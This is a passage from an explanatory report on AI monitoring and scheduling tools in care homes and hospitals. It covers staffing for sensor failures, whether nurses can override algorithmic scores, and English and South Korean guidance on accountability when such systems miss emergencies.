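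An agency replacement doesn't know the residents, and a colleague hired after the rounds stopped may never have made one. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can shut down from those they have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A care home at night is the second kind. She concluded that if a process can fail too fast for people to respond, and the consequences would be unacceptable, it should not be built without a reliable automatic response. Care homes have more time than that, but the same reasoning applies to staffing. If a home cannot restore some form of round within an hour or two of a failure, it has cut its night team too far.

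Keeping two people per home on call would use up part of the savings, although they would be paid mostly to sleep. Neighbouring homes on different suppliers' systems could also share them, because those homes are unlikely to lose their sensors on the same night.

### Who can overrule the software?

Staff who notice an error also need permission to act on it. Advisory Board (2024) reports on a survey of US nurses, apparently by the union National Nurses United. Among nurses whose workplaces used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their clinical judgement. Of all nurses surveyed, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

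An opinion piece in American Nurse, which seems to describe the same survey of 2,300 nurses, claims that most nurses in places where AI heavily directs care cannot override it. This conflicts with the 40% figure, unless it refers to a different group or question. It also reports that 69% of nurses in such places say the algorithm routinely contradicts what they know is right. These contradictions are worth investigating, but they are not all software errors, since nurses can be wrong too.

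The union is not a neutral source. It is more critical of AI than other US unions and wants minimum staffing laws, as Mills Rodrigo describes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. It has also called for protection for nurses who override AI (OR Manager, 2025). Its members may have answered the survey because they were already unhappy. Even so, whether a nurse can edit a score is a fact about her workplace, so it is less open to exaggeration than her opinion of the software.

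Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, give a fuller picture of what nurses experience. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry. The institute calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, and Wells and Park argue that the spread of AI through healthcare is haphazard and poses significant risks to workers and patients. Their evidence includes focus groups with nurses, and they examine a scheduling tool, a charting tool and Oxevision, the bedroom camera from the English psychiatric wards.

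The report opens with a day in the life of Susan, a fictional nurse the researchers created by combining the experiences of real ones. Susan has asked not to work a particular night shift, but for a week she can't find anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system. During the shift, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns interrupts her visit to one patient and sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Later she corrects AI-written summaries, and by morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

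Susan is a composite character, so her case shows what can happen but not how often. Part of her problem is also older than AI, because nurses had trouble changing their shifts when managers drew up the rota by hand. But she could at least argue with a manager who refused. Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. That could easily discourage nurses from overruling the software, since a nurse who turns out to be wrong can blame it only if she followed it.

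Staff who are fully free to overrule the software will sometimes do so when it is right. But a needless check does far less harm than a dismissed emergency, so a home could let anyone on shift add a check or call for help without permission, and require a visit before anyone dismisses an alert. Without enough staff to make those visits, the rule would go unfollowed, like the instruction at EPUT, where staff reset an alert without going to the room.

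Much less is on record about what care workers think. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, collected views over the summer to inform future government guidance in England, but these came from technology suppliers, sector organisations and local authorities. Care workers often know things that these groups don't. In the dementia home where day nurses had set the alarms badly, the settings improved once the night staff took over. This supports letting the people who answer the alerts control the threshold.

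### What the government asks of English providers

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued jointly by the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, sets out the government's position for England. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. It is mainly for local authorities, but the departments intend its principles to apply to other organisations that provide social care, and they say later guidance will build on it.

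The principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This puts the duty on the employer, which is right because an individual carer can't arrange silent running or an on-call list.

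Most of the uses the guidance lists are office work, such as transcribing case notes, translating and searching long case histories. One use, identifying gaps in support, comes closer to deciding who gets care. The government's main example is a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the time to write up a care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The average assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Less typing is good, but a shorter conversation gives a social worker less time to notice an empty fridge or a bruise. Whether that was lost in Swindon depends on how social workers had used the extra hour.

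The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026) gives care homes more specific advice. If a provider uses AI in care planning, a member of care staff must review the plan for accuracy. The department is more enthusiastic about sensors. It recommends acoustic monitoring, especially at night, because it reduces the need for frequent, intrusive checks. It also links to a case study of one home where falls dropped by 84% with Nobi lamps, although the larger evaluation of the same lamps found a drop of about a third.

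The department even writes that an AI system "has the capability to think independently", much like a human. But a sensor that has lost its connection can't work out why a room has gone quiet. The department's claim is bad advice for a night manager because it encourages the trust that leads people to stop checking.

Its guidelines of 8 October on buying digital telecare are more useful on failure, though they were not written for AI. They recommend that buyers settle at the bidding stage what each party will do when a service fails, and that suppliers look for faults themselves and alert care providers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved*. South Korea is developing an AI caregiver to watch over older and disabled people around the clock, but its published call for bids doesn't say how the parties would share legal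 liability for a missed emergency. A centre to monitor the performance and errors of such systems is not due until 2028. Song Moon-sun, a welfare researcher at Kangnam University, told the newspaper that older and disabled people would find it practically impossible to prove a defect in a complex algorithm by themselves.

A contract that names who handles a failure still has to be tested. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, says in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that it encourages AI where it benefits people and makes services more effective. Its inspectors could ask any home with night sensors when it last staged a fall as a test, how long help took to arrive, and who the manager would ring if every sensor stopped working that night.
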